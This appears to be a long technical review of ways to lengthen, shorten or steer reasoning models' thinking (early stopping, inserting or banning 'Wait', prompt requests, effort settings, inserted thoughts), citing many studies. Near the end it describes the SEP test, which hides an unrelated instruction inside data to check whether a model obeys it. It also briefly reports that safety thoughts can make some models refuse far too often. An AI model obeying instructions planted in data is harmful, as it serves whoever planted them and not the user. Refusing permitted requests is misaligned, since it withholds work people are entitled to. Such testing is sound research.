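The bias stopped most of the extra reasoning on the 99 affected problems, and the model then solved 12 fewer of them. The most likely explanation is that some of this reasoning was useful, because DEER had ended the thinking too early and left the model to finish reasoning in its answer.

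QwQ-32B's results on MATH-500 fit this explanation. DEER stopped the model early on 443 of the 500 problems, and the model's trial answer was correct on 332 of those. Its final answer was correct on about 461 of the 500. Even if the model solved all 57 problems that DEER didn't interrupt, it must have corrected at least 72 wrong trial answers after the inserted tag, unless the scoring rejected some correct trial answers because of their formatting. The model also wrote a second tag after 76.6% of the wrong trial answers, but after only about 35% of the correct ones.

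The 12-point drop probably overstates how useful the leaked reasoning was. A response with a second tag has usually reached a conclusion, while the other group includes responses that hit the token limit without answering. Almost any disturbance would therefore tend to lower the first group's accuracy and raise the second's. The bias itself can also keep a model from finishing. In one example, R1-Distill-14B reached the correct answer after a second tag without the bias, but with it the model repeated "Wait, let me continue" until it ran out of tokens.

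### Ending the thinking with a sentence

Changing attention requires access to the model's internal computation, but Koh and colleagues also tried simpler changes to the text. They compared these changes on R1-Distill-14B, using the same thinking that DEER had cut short.

| What follows the shortened thinking | Accuracy | Second tag | Answering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-thinking tag | 73.3% | 16.3% | 1,252 |
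| The tag, with attention bias | 75.1% | 3.8% | 667 |
| The tag twice | 73.3% | 4.4% | 761 |
| A sentence announcing the final answer, then the tag | 74.6% | 0.1% | 444 |
| The tag, then the start of an answer box | 74.2% | 1.6% | 136 |
| The tag, with any second tag banned | 69.4% | 0% | 2,189 |

Banning the second tag reduced its rate to zero but gave the worst result, because the model kept reasoning and could no longer mark where the reasoning ended. A low rate of second tags therefore does not by itself show that the reasoning has stopped.

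The announcement nearly eliminated second tags and cut the answers to about a third of their length, without lowering average accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 87.4% to 89.6%, so the model did at least as well overall without the leaked reasoning, even though that reasoning had helped on some problems. Qwen3's sentence about limited time has a similar form. Adding such a sentence before the tag is an easy first thing to try when ending a model's thinking early, although Koh and colleagues tested it on only one model and one stopping rule.

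## Lengthening the thinking phase with "Wait"

Budget forcing can also make a model think for longer. When the model produces its end-of-thinking tag, the software replaces the tag with "Wait", and the model continues, often by checking its work. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported in *s1* that this raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%. Later experiments found smaller or less reliable gains, and some models do about as well when the software prevents them from writing "Wait".

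### The procedure

The method has four steps:

1. The model thinks until it is about to write the end-of-thinking tag.
2. The software blocks the tag and adds "Wait" to the thinking.
3. The model continues from that word.
4. When the model tries to stop again, the software either repeats the replacement or, after a set number of times, lets the tag through so that the model can answer.

In one example, the model s1-32B had to count the letter "r" in "raspberry". It went through the letters and got two. After the software added "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and got three.

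Adding "Wait" requires no training, but Muennighoff and colleagues used it on a model they had already fine-tuned. They made that model, s1-32B, by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. The fine-tuning raised the AIME 2024 score by 23.3 points, from 26.7% to 50.0%, and "Wait" added another 6.7 points, bringing it to 56.7%.

### How large the gain is

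The rise from 50.0% to 56.7% is a change from 15 to 17 correct answers out of 30. Both settings used the same problems, so only problems whose outcome changed affect the comparison. This makes the comparison less uncertain than the standard error of a single score near 50%, about 9 percentage points, would suggest. But if exactly two outcomes changed, and each was equally likely to go either way, both would improve by chance a quarter of the time.

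Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove this noise. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could still change noticeably between runs, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token and then everything after it. Pausing and resuming a response, as budget forcing does, can be enough to cause this.

They also tested a second model, s1.1, which they had fine-tuned on the same questions with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

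| Model | Times "Wait" was added | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B | 0 | 50.0% | 26.7% | 56.6% | 92.6% |
| s1-32B | 1 | 53.3% | 30.0% | 59.6% | 92.8% |
| s1-32B | 2 | 53.3% | 33.3% | 59.6% | 93.0% |
| s1-32B | 4 | 56.7% | 36.7% | 58.6% | 92.2% |
| s1.1 | 0 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 60.6% | 94.4% |
| s1.1 | 1 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 62.6% | 95.4% |
| s1.1 | 2 | 56.7% | 50.0% | 63.6% | 95.4% |

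The AIME 2025 results add to the evidence that "Wait" helps s1-32B, which solved five more problems across the two years of AIME. The better model, s1.1, did not improve in either year. Both models improved by up to 3 points on GPQA, or six of its 198 questions.

There is little evidence that "Wait" is the best word to add. With two replacements, "Wait" scored 53.3% on AIME 2024, while "Hmm" and "Alternatively" scored 50.0%, a difference of one problem. "Hmm" did as well as "Wait" on GPQA and MATH-500. Adding some word seems to help, because blocking the tag without adding text lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 93.0% to 90.2%. Accuracy levelled off by six replacements, and too many replacements could send the model into repetitive loops.

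### Why the scaling curve is misleading

Muennighoff and colleagues presented a rising curve of accuracy against the number of thinking tokens as evidence that s1-32B benefits from more thinking. Only the last three points on the detailed AIME curve come from adding "Wait", while the rest come from using a token limit to end the thinking early.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, showed that length limits alone produce such a curve. Wu cut off responses to AIME 2024 problems at different lengths and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy rose with the limit for s1-32B, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen2.5 models, although nobody had trained the Qwen models on long reasoning. This is probably because problems need solutions of different lengths, so each increase in the limit lets the model finish a few more. The lower part of the curve therefore can't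 show whether a model benefits from thinking past the point where it would normally stop.

### Repeated answers and changed answers

Wu also studied what happens after "Wait". In the published outputs of s1-32B, accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. The early gains were also partly offset by losses. Of two problems, the model solved only the first after one "Wait" and only the second after two. The net gain of a few problems is therefore weaker evidence than if every change had been an improvement.

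Wu then added "Wait" twice to the responses of four other models. The averages below cover three runs on AIME 2024 at a temperature of 0.7, except DeepSeek-V3's, which covers two because the model produced nonsense in the third.

| Model | Accuracy, no "Wait" | After one | After two | Same answer after the first "Wait" | Second continuation identical to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
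| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% | 55.6% |

Average accuracy never fell, but the largest gain was only one problem per run. Most answers stayed the same. DeepSeek-V3 often opened with a phrase about checking again and then repeated its previous text word for word. Raising the temperature to about 2 made the text more varied but lowered accuracy for most models.

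When the answers did change, they didn't always improve. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model first answered 9.11, switched to 9.8 after "Wait", and returned to 9.11 after another "Wait". A user who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell when to stop adding "Wait". These experiments differ somewhat from the original method because three of the four models have no thinking block, so "Wait" came after their finished response.

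### What happens when thinking gets very long

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) extended the thinking of three R1-Distill models much further, testing them on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In one experiment, they repeatedly replaced the end-of-thinking tag with "Wait". In another, they set an exact number of thinking tokens, from 256 to 16,384, adding "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped early and closing the thinking block at the chosen length.

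Repeating "Wait" first raised accuracy and then lowered it. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B normally thought for 385 tokens and scored 82.2%. It reached 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, but by 15,980 tokens it had dropped to 70.3%. On MATH-500, the same model gained 1.5 points when its thinking grew from 2,657 to 4,983 tokens. At 16,109 tokens it scored 78.3%, compared with 83.2% for normal thinking. In the exact-length experiment, accuracy also fell as the required number of tokens grew.

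With 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, a majority vote over several shorter, independent responses scored about 92%, roughly 22 points more than a single response extended with "Wait". Muennighoff and colleagues had concluded that longer thinking beats voting, but their main comparison took the votes from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct before it was fine-tuned.

#### The variance explanation

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the initial gain is largely an illusion. On their account, "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied, which helps at first because some of the new answers happen to be right. They illustrate this with a model whose answers follow a bell curve and whose reward is another bell curve, centred on the best answer. The average reward is

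R = 1 / √(2πS) × exp(−d² / (2S))

where d is the distance between the centres of the two curves and S is the sum of their variances. The exponential term increases as the answers spread towards the best one, and the first term decreases as they spread too thinly. R is highest when S = d².

Suppose d = 3 and the reward curve has a variance of 1. If the answers also have a variance of 1, then S = 2 and R is about 0.030. Raising the variance of the answers to 8 gives S = 9 and raises R to about 0.081. At a variance of 99, R falls back to about 0.038. The centre of the answers is the same in all three cases, so the improvement comes only from the spread.

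To check whether real models behave this way, the researchers sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 with normal thinking to 2.79 at 6,136 tokens. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved slightly, and reached 3.0 by the end.

The growing spread plausibly explains the later decline, but it explains the early gain less well. A model that already answers 82% of questions correctly has many more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, so random variation would probably have lowered its score. The rise to 87.3% therefore suggests that the model corrected some mistakes. The experiments cover only distilled models with at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may tolerate more thinking.

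### Forcing a model trained to be brief

In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing a model to continue recovers the accuracy it lost by learning to stop early. They first trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on mathematics, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per response and no reward for unfinished responses.

At the same limit, the trained model beat the original by 35 points on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it scored 30 points lower than the original, because it still used only about 5,000 tokens on average while the original used about 27,000. The researchers then removed the trained model's answer and end-of-thinking tag, added "Wait" and let the model continue, up to four times per response.

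| Test, with a 64,000-token limit | Gap to the original model before forcing | Change with "Wait" | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | about 30 points | 0.0 | 2,580 |
| GPQA | 9.1 points | +2.7 | 2,740 |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.0 points | +5.0 | 2,650 |

The extra thinking recovered none of the loss on AIME, under a third on GPQA and about half on LiveCodeBench. When responses were limited to 4,000 tokens, forcing extra thinking lowered accuracy by 36 points on AIME and 51 on GPQA, presumably because many responses reached the limit before giving an answer.

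Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that the training compressed the model's reasoning rather than only teaching it to stop sooner. The experiment more firmly supports a narrower claim, that adding "Wait" four times did not restart long reasoning. With those additions, the model reached only about 7,500 tokens on AIME, far below the original's 27,000. The experiment doesn't show how the model would score if another method did restart long reasoning.

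A model's training also affects how well this method works. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on reasoning cut off at about 4,000 tokens, it lost even more accuracy at high limits, but fine-tuning on solutions that were naturally that short did not cause this loss.

### Banning the word

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried the opposite in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. Their method, NoWait, bans 17 words during generation, including "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "however", "check", "maybe" and "now". They based the list on the most frequent words of this kind in 32 runs of QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. For each model, they then collected every token containing one of the words and removed unsuitable matches by hand, such as "Ohio" for "oh".

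The results below are averages over five runs.

| Model and test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, NoWait | Tokens, normal | Tokens, NoWait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | 7,542 | 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | 14,142 | 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 6,366 | 4,524 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 15,161 | 11,185 |
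| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B, AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 6,424 | 5,560 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 12,720 | 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

Responses became 13% to 31% shorter, while accuracy went up in five cases and down in four. The accuracy gains may come partly from the scoring, which counted a response as wrong if its thinking reached 32,768 tokens. Shorter responses are less likely to reach that limit.

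The ban also doesn't stop models from checking their work. In one AMC example, Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid solution and tested the remaining one in the original equations. Without the ban, it had derived essentially the same result five times. The savings seem to come mostly from less repetition. The banned list also includes common words like "but" and "now", so the results can't isolate the effect of "wait".

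NoWait did worse on images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's responses became 40% to 60% shorter, but its accuracy fell on all four image tests, by 1.8 to 7.3 points. It lost the most on EMMA-mini, where it also wrote the longest responses. QvQ-72B-Preview lost between 0.1 and 4.0 points on the same tests.

The ban also lowered the scores of smaller Qwen3 models, by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues compared these 4B, 8B and 14B models, which were distilled (trained on larger models' outputs), with Qwen3-32B, which Qwen's developers trained with reinforcement learning. They attribute the losses to the type of training and suggest that distilled models depend more on the wording they learned. Qwen3-32B is also the largest of the four, so size could be the cause instead. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus has 14 billion parameters and kept its accuracy, so size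 alone is unlikely to explain the losses.

### Where "wait" comes from and what it signals

Models usually pick up the word "wait" from their training data. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through the training of open models. Olmo-3-7B wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during its main pretraining. The rate rose to 4.0 after mid-training, a later stage whose data included written-out reasoning. Developers fine-tuned 14 models on reasoning examples, each starting from a base model that didn't use the word, and 13 of them adopted it.

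Reinforcement learning rarely introduces "wait" by itself, even when it makes a model much better at mathematics. In 18 training runs on base models that lacked the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 43 points, and the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of them. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 512 solutions with sentences beginning "Wait," and then applied reinforcement learning. The word disappeared while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

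When a model writes "wait", that is some evidence of an error in the preceding text. Kou and colleagues gave Olmo-3 partial solutions, some with an arithmetic mistake in the last step, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. The base model did so after 47.1% of the mistakes and 19.9% of the correct steps. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%.

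A standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. If the word appeared equally often after mistakes and correct steps, d′ would be zero. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29 with training, so the word became a better signal of errors, even though it still followed a quarter of the correct steps.

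Inserting "Wait" can also prompt a revision when nothing is wrong. Kou and colleagues added "Wait," after steps that a judge had marked as correct. The Olmo-3 model trained with reinforcement learning then revised the step in 20.8% of its continuations, compared with 5.5% after the neutral word "Next,". "Hold on," had about the same effect as "Wait,". Very few of the revisions replaced a correct value with a wrong one.

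The direction of this effect is more certain than its size, which the researchers say their test doesn't identify. A language model judged what counted as a revision, and such judgements proved unreliable elsewhere in the project. On one set of sentences from the base model, the main judge put the revision rate at 26.0%, while human annotators put it at 1.3%.

### When to add the word and when to ban it

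Adding "Wait" and banning it can both appear to help because the experiments measure different benefits. Muennighoff and colleagues wanted higher accuracy and accepted longer responses. NoWait mainly shortens responses and leaves accuracy roughly unchanged.

The models also differed in how much they already thought. Even with forcing, s1-32B averaged about 7,300 thinking tokens on AIME 2024, while the three text models in the NoWait experiments averaged between 12,700 and 16,300 tokens per AIME response before the ban. A model that stops after a short attempt may not have checked its answer, whereas one that has already checked several times gains little from another "Wait" and has more repetition to remove. The early improvement on GSM8K fits this explanation, since that model normally stopped after 385 tokens.

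Accuracy matters too. Suppose that another "Wait" corrects a wrong answer with probability a and spoils a correct one with probability b. If the model's accuracy is p, the expected change is

(1 − p) × a − p × b

If adding "Wait" corrects a = 10% of wrong answers and makes b = 3% of right answers wrong, a model that is right half the time gains 3.5 points, but one that is right 80% of the time loses 0.4. These percentages are invented, and real ones will vary with the model and the task. One way to estimate them is to add "Wait" once to a few hundred responses to questions with known answers and count the changes in each direction. These counts are more informative than the net score, which can stay the same while many individual answers change.

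## Asking for more or less reasoning in words

Adding or banning "Wait" requires control over the model's output, which users of closed models don't have. They can still write "think step by step", "think hard" or "be brief" in the prompt, state a token limit, or ask for only a few words per step. Reasoning models follow these requests much less closely in their thinking than in their answers.

### Words, trained switches and software keywords

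Some short phrases in a prompt are more than requests, although they look the same to the person typing them.

| Type | Example | What responds to it | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | "Think step by step." | The model, as it would to any other sentence | Varies between models |
| Trained switch | /no_think in Qwen3 | The model, which learned a fixed response to these characters | Unreliable on a model without that training |
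| Software keyword | "ultrathink" in Claude Code in 2025 | A program that reads the message and changes a setting | An ordinary word in any other program |

A model learns to follow a trained switch from many examples. Zhan and colleagues used about 10 million examples in the first training stage of KAT-V1, with tokens such as "think_on" and "think_off" to mark whether the model should reason. A switch may have little effect on a model without a thinking mode, as with /no_think on Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

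A software keyword is a phrase that the program detects and acts on before the model runs. In 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, looked for phrases from "think" and "think hard" up to "ultrathink" in the user's message and allowed more thinking tokens for the stronger ones. In a program without this feature, the same words were only a request to the model. Developers can change such keywords with any update, so users should check the current documentation.

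### What "think step by step" adds

Step-by-step prompting began with worked examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that models solved many more arithmetic problems when the examples in the prompt included the reasoning. But users had to write a new prompt for each task, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Kojima and colleagues removed this need in 2022 with a general phrase, "Let's think step by step."

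The phrase originally worked more like the start of an answer than a request. In the template in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), it comes directly after "Answer:", so a base model continues from it. In a chat, users normally put the phrase in their message, and the model can respond in any way.

Even for models without a thinking phase, the benefit of asking for reasoning depends on the task. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which analysed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, direct answers were almost as accurate as those with reasoning unless the question or response contained an equals sign.

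Newer models often write out their reasoning unasked, so prompting them to think step by step adds less. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, using Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. They compared step-by-step prompting with two kinds of direct answer. For a requested answer, the prompt asked for only the final answer. For a forced answer, they also began the answer for the model and limited it to 16 more tokens.

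| Test | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (398 questions with numerical answers) | 2.7 points | 16.0 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language, 100 questions) | 8.0 points | 16.2 points |
| GSM8K (100 questions) | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |

The gains differ because Qwen4-Max often reasoned despite the request. Its requested answers ran past 16 tokens on 79% of the MATH-500 questions. A language model used as a judge read 80 of its long answers from the three tests and found a reasoning step in every one. If long answers are as accurate as step-by-step ones, and short answers are as accurate as forced ones, then

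gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

where w is the share of long answers. For MATH-500, this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7. Written reasoning was therefore valuable to this model, but the instruction to reason added little. It probably adds even less to an ordinary question. When the prompt gave no instruction about showing working, the 29 smaller models in the same project gave long answers to practically every GSM8K question.

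The evidence is thinner for models with thinking switched on, but it also suggests small effects. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry reasoning model at three stages of training, with eight responses to each of 5,000 reactions. When the model was asked to think more, its accuracy was 0.90, 0.26 and 0.42 points lower at the three stages, but only the first drop was statistically significant. That drop came from answers the scoring program couldn't read, and accuracy among readable answers rose by about a point. Asking the model to commit to an answer or to consider alternatives didn't improve overall accuracy either.

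Advice to write "think hard" has weaker support. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) recommends it for closed models and reports more consistent results, but illustrates this with individual conversations. It also warns that step-by-step prompting reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 36.3%, but the cited comparison is with GPT-4o, a different model, so it can't isolate the prompt's effect.

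### Asking for fewer words

The simplest way to ask for shorter reasoning is to state a limit in the prompt. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) lists earlier methods that limit words, characters, tokens or steps this way, and notes that none controls length precisely. One of them, TALE, first asks a model to estimate how many tokens a question needs, then includes that number in the prompt. This lets the limit vary with the difficulty of the question, but it takes an extra model call and depends on the estimate.

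In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) limited the length of each step instead of the whole response. They asked models to think step by step but to use at most five words per step. In one problem, Jason has 20 lollipops, gives some away and has 12 left. A normal step-by-step answer takes several sentences, while the draft is just "20 − x = 12; x = 20 − 12 = 8". The number of steps is unlimited, so a hard problem can still get a long solution. *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) objects that a model might make up for shorter steps by writing more of them.

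On GSM8K, the method worked well when the prompt also contained handwritten examples of such drafts.

| Model and prompt | Direct answer | Step by step | Chain of Draft | Tokens, step by step | Tokens, Chain of Draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 53.3% | 95.4% | 91.1% | 205 | 44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 64.6% | 95.8% | 91.4% | 190 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 56.9% | 94.8% | 84.4% | 278 | 76 |
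| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no examples | 61.9% | 90.4% | 65.5% | 249 | 74 |

With examples, both models used about a fifth of the tokens and lost around 4 points of accuracy. Without them, Claude lost almost all the benefit of reasoning. Xu and colleagues suggest that such drafts are rare in training data, so a model needs examples first. The method also reduced accuracy more on models with about 3 billion parameters or fewer. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, for example, it scored 43.1%, compared with 59.1% for ordinary step-by-step prompting.

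None of these models has a separate thinking phase that runs by default. Their drafts were part of the visible answer, where models follow instructions fairly well, so the savings may not carry over to a reasoning model's thinking block.

### How closely reasoning models obey

Requesting a specific number of thinking tokens only loosely controls how long a model thinks. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 433 thinking tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. Quadrupling the requested length increased thinking by only 70%, and accuracy stayed about the same. The length seems to depend more on the problem than on the number in the prompt.

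Models are also poor at following other rules while they think. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight reasoning models on 300 questions, each with a rule such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. The rule applied either to the thinking or to reasoning written in the main response. On average, the models followed it in 15.6% of thinking blocks and 57.3% of main responses. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 had the best result for thinking, at 25.0%, compared with 78.7% in its main responses.

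How often models complied varied greatly by rule. DeepSeek-R1 always thought in the requested language, but no model thought entirely in capital letters or in JSON. When a prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words, it began by discussing the limit and so exceeded it. The benchmark's word limits were strict. GPT-OSS-120B met them in only about a fifth of its responses when not asked to, and the other models usually write more than it does.

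The models also tended to comply less on tests where they were less accurate. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance averaged 0.78, although it was calculated from just five tests per model. Telling a model that it had broken the rule and letting it try again raised average compliance by 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. Kwon and colleagues suspect that compliance is low because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and gives little weight to how the thinking is written.

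#### Brevity prompts compared with enforced limits

When a request for brevity does shorten the thinking, it can help one model and harm another. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) tested seven open-weight reasoning models on six sets of programming tasks, with up to 32,000 tokens per response. They counted how often a model used all its allowed tokens on thinking and never gave an answer, which they call overflow.

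One prompt told the model to skip step-by-step reasoning and briefly consider inputs, outputs, unusual cases and design choices. It cut Qwen3-8B's overflow rate from 21.4% to 3.6% with similar accuracy. Qwen3-32B seldom overflowed without it, and the same prompt and a general request to be concise lowered its accuracy by 17 to 19 points. Stating a limit of 8,000 thinking tokens mostly preserved its accuracy. For OpenReason-7B, an NVIDIA model, every tested prompt made overflow more common.

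The stated limit had little effect on how long most models reasoned. Only Olmo-3-7B had a substantial drop in the share of responses with more than 8,000 thinking tokens, from 36% to 22%. A likely reason for the limited effect is that 94% of the responses over that length were stuck repeating the same text, and a sentence in the prompt can do little to stop a loop thousands of tokens later.

Inserting the end-of-thinking tag at a set length does stop the loop. This raised the average accuracy of CodeReason-7B, another NVIDIA model, by almost 20 points. With even the most effective prompt, the model still overflowed on more than 45% of tasks. The 20-point gain is somewhat overstated because Twist and colleagues picked the best limit after seeing the scores. Still, users who can enforce a limit have good reason to do so instead of asking for one in the prompt.

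### Detecting an instruction and acting on it

An instruction can fail even when the model has clearly detected it. *Think Less, Code Better* (Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues, 2026), an ACL student workshop paper, examined this in small code models, which are not reasoning models. It compared results on programming problems with and without the comment "# Think step by step before implementing" placed before them.

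They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector h for every token. From the vector at the prompt's last token, the probe calculates the probability that the prompt contained the comment:

P(comment | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w and b are fitted to examples, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. In all four small models, the probe was over 90% accurate within the first four layers. But the comment's effect on HumanEval scores varied greatly between models.

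| Model | No comment | With comment | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, base | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, base | 9.1% | 6.7% | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, instruction-tuned | 67.7% | 65.9% | −1.8 |

The two DeepSeek changes are small enough to be due to chance. The high probe accuracy is unsurprising, since only one of the two prompts contains the extra line. A probe shows that the activations differ, but the later layers determine what the model writes, and training shapes how they use that difference. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that the base Qwen model treats the comment as documentation that normally precedes code, while the instruction-tuned version treats it as a request for an explanation.

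Response lengths fit this account. The comment shortened the base Qwen model's average response from 317 tokens to 253 but lengthened the instruction-tuned Qwen model's from 227 to 339. With a limit of 512 tokens, the share of the tuned model's responses that were cut off rose from 1.2% to 9.1%, and all of the cut-off responses failed. They explain about a third of the tuned Qwen model's loss, and the rest came from worse code in responses that finished. The tuned DeepSeek model's average response length changed by only two tokens.

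The harm also disappeared in larger instruction-tuned Qwen models. The changes were −0.6 points at 7 billion parameters and +2.4 points at 14 billion, neither statistically significant. So the same sentence can have opposite effects within one model family, even when every version detects it.

### When to use an effort setting

For users of closed models who want more or less reasoning in general, the provider's effort setting is usually the better first choice. The setting often reaches the model as text too, as in Claude and Qwen3.8. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) notes that the effort levels of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, also work by changing the template or system prompt. Unlike with a user's own wording, the developer chose this text and has presumably trained the model to respond to it.

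Such text can affect answers even when no thinking follows. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B and several Gemma models their thinking-mode prompts, including Qwen's effort line or Gemma's thinking flag, but with an empty thought. Their accuracy on questions about images and video was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than when thinking was switched off properly. Using the official setting to turn thinking off is therefore safer than leaving thinking on and suppressing it some other way.

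Higher effort doesn't help on every task. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), raising gpt-oss-20b from low to medium effort and switching thinking on in two Gemma 4 models improved their success at building mechanical simulations by between 5% and 9%, but thinking could make Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 worse. On questions about what other people believe or intend, DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated among its longest responses, according to *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026). This doesn't prove that longer thinking caused the errors, because hard questions could cause both long responses and errors.

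None of these experiments compares an effort setting with a worded request on the same model, so the evidence for preferring the setting is indirect. Models often ignore requests about their thinking, and a brevity prompt can lower a capable model's score by many points. Words are still useful for specifying what to reason about, such as checking the units or considering a particular exception, which an effort setting can't do. Neither method guarantees a maximum length, so a strict budget needs an enforced token limit that leaves enough room for the answer.

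## Writing into the thinking block to change what a model does

Opening cues and added words like "Wait" mostly affect whether and how long a model reasons. A full sentence in the thinking block can also affect what it reasons about, for example by stating a rule to follow or a priority to respect. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) tested such sentences on open-weight reasoning models and found that they improved instruction following, resistance to misplaced instructions, and refusal of harmful requests. Putting the same reminder in the prompt gives part of the benefit, and later work found that safety sentences can make some models refuse far too often.

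### Restating the request as a thought

Suppose a user asks for five famous mothers in JSON, a data format that programs can read. A reasoning model may think at length about whom to include, forget the format, and answer with an ordinary list. The user could add "Ensure the format is JSON." to the prompt. Thinking Intervention puts the reminder in the model's own turn:

1. The user's request stays as it is.
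2. The software opens the thinking block and writes "I should generate 5 famous moms and put them in a JSON format."
3. The model continues from that sentence, closes the block when it has finished thinking, and answers.

The inserted sentence only repeats the rule at the point where the reasoning starts, in words the model could have written itself. Software can also insert a sentence later, for example after the model writes "wait" or just before the thinking ends, but the researchers got the best results by inserting it at the start.

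The experiment measured the effect on IFEval, a set of about 500 requests with rules that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. GPT-4o picked out the rules in each request and wrote a reminder, and a script put "I should" in front of it to make it a thought. A response counted as correct only if it followed every rule. The scoring was strict, so even a polite introduction before valid JSON made a response fail.

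| Model | Request alone | With the thought | With the reminder in the prompt | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.1% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 62.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 70.4% | 75.4% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.4% | 77.1% | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.3% | 82.3% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56.6% | 65.4% | 62.9% | 66.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 79.9% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 82.4% |

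On average across the six models, the thought raised accuracy by 5.0 points and the reminder by 3.9. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from restating the rules, and only a little from putting them in the thinking block. GPT-4o also helped the smaller models by identifying the rules beforehand.

### Ignoring instructions in the data

A model that summarises a document should not obey instructions it finds inside the document. The SEP test checks this by hiding an unrelated request in the data. In one example, the task is to summarise meeting notes that include a request to say what books are made of. A response passes if it doesn't contain the answer to the hidden request. The inserted thought was to follow the instructions in the task block and none in the data block.

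| Model | Prompt alone | With the thought | With a reminder in the prompt | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
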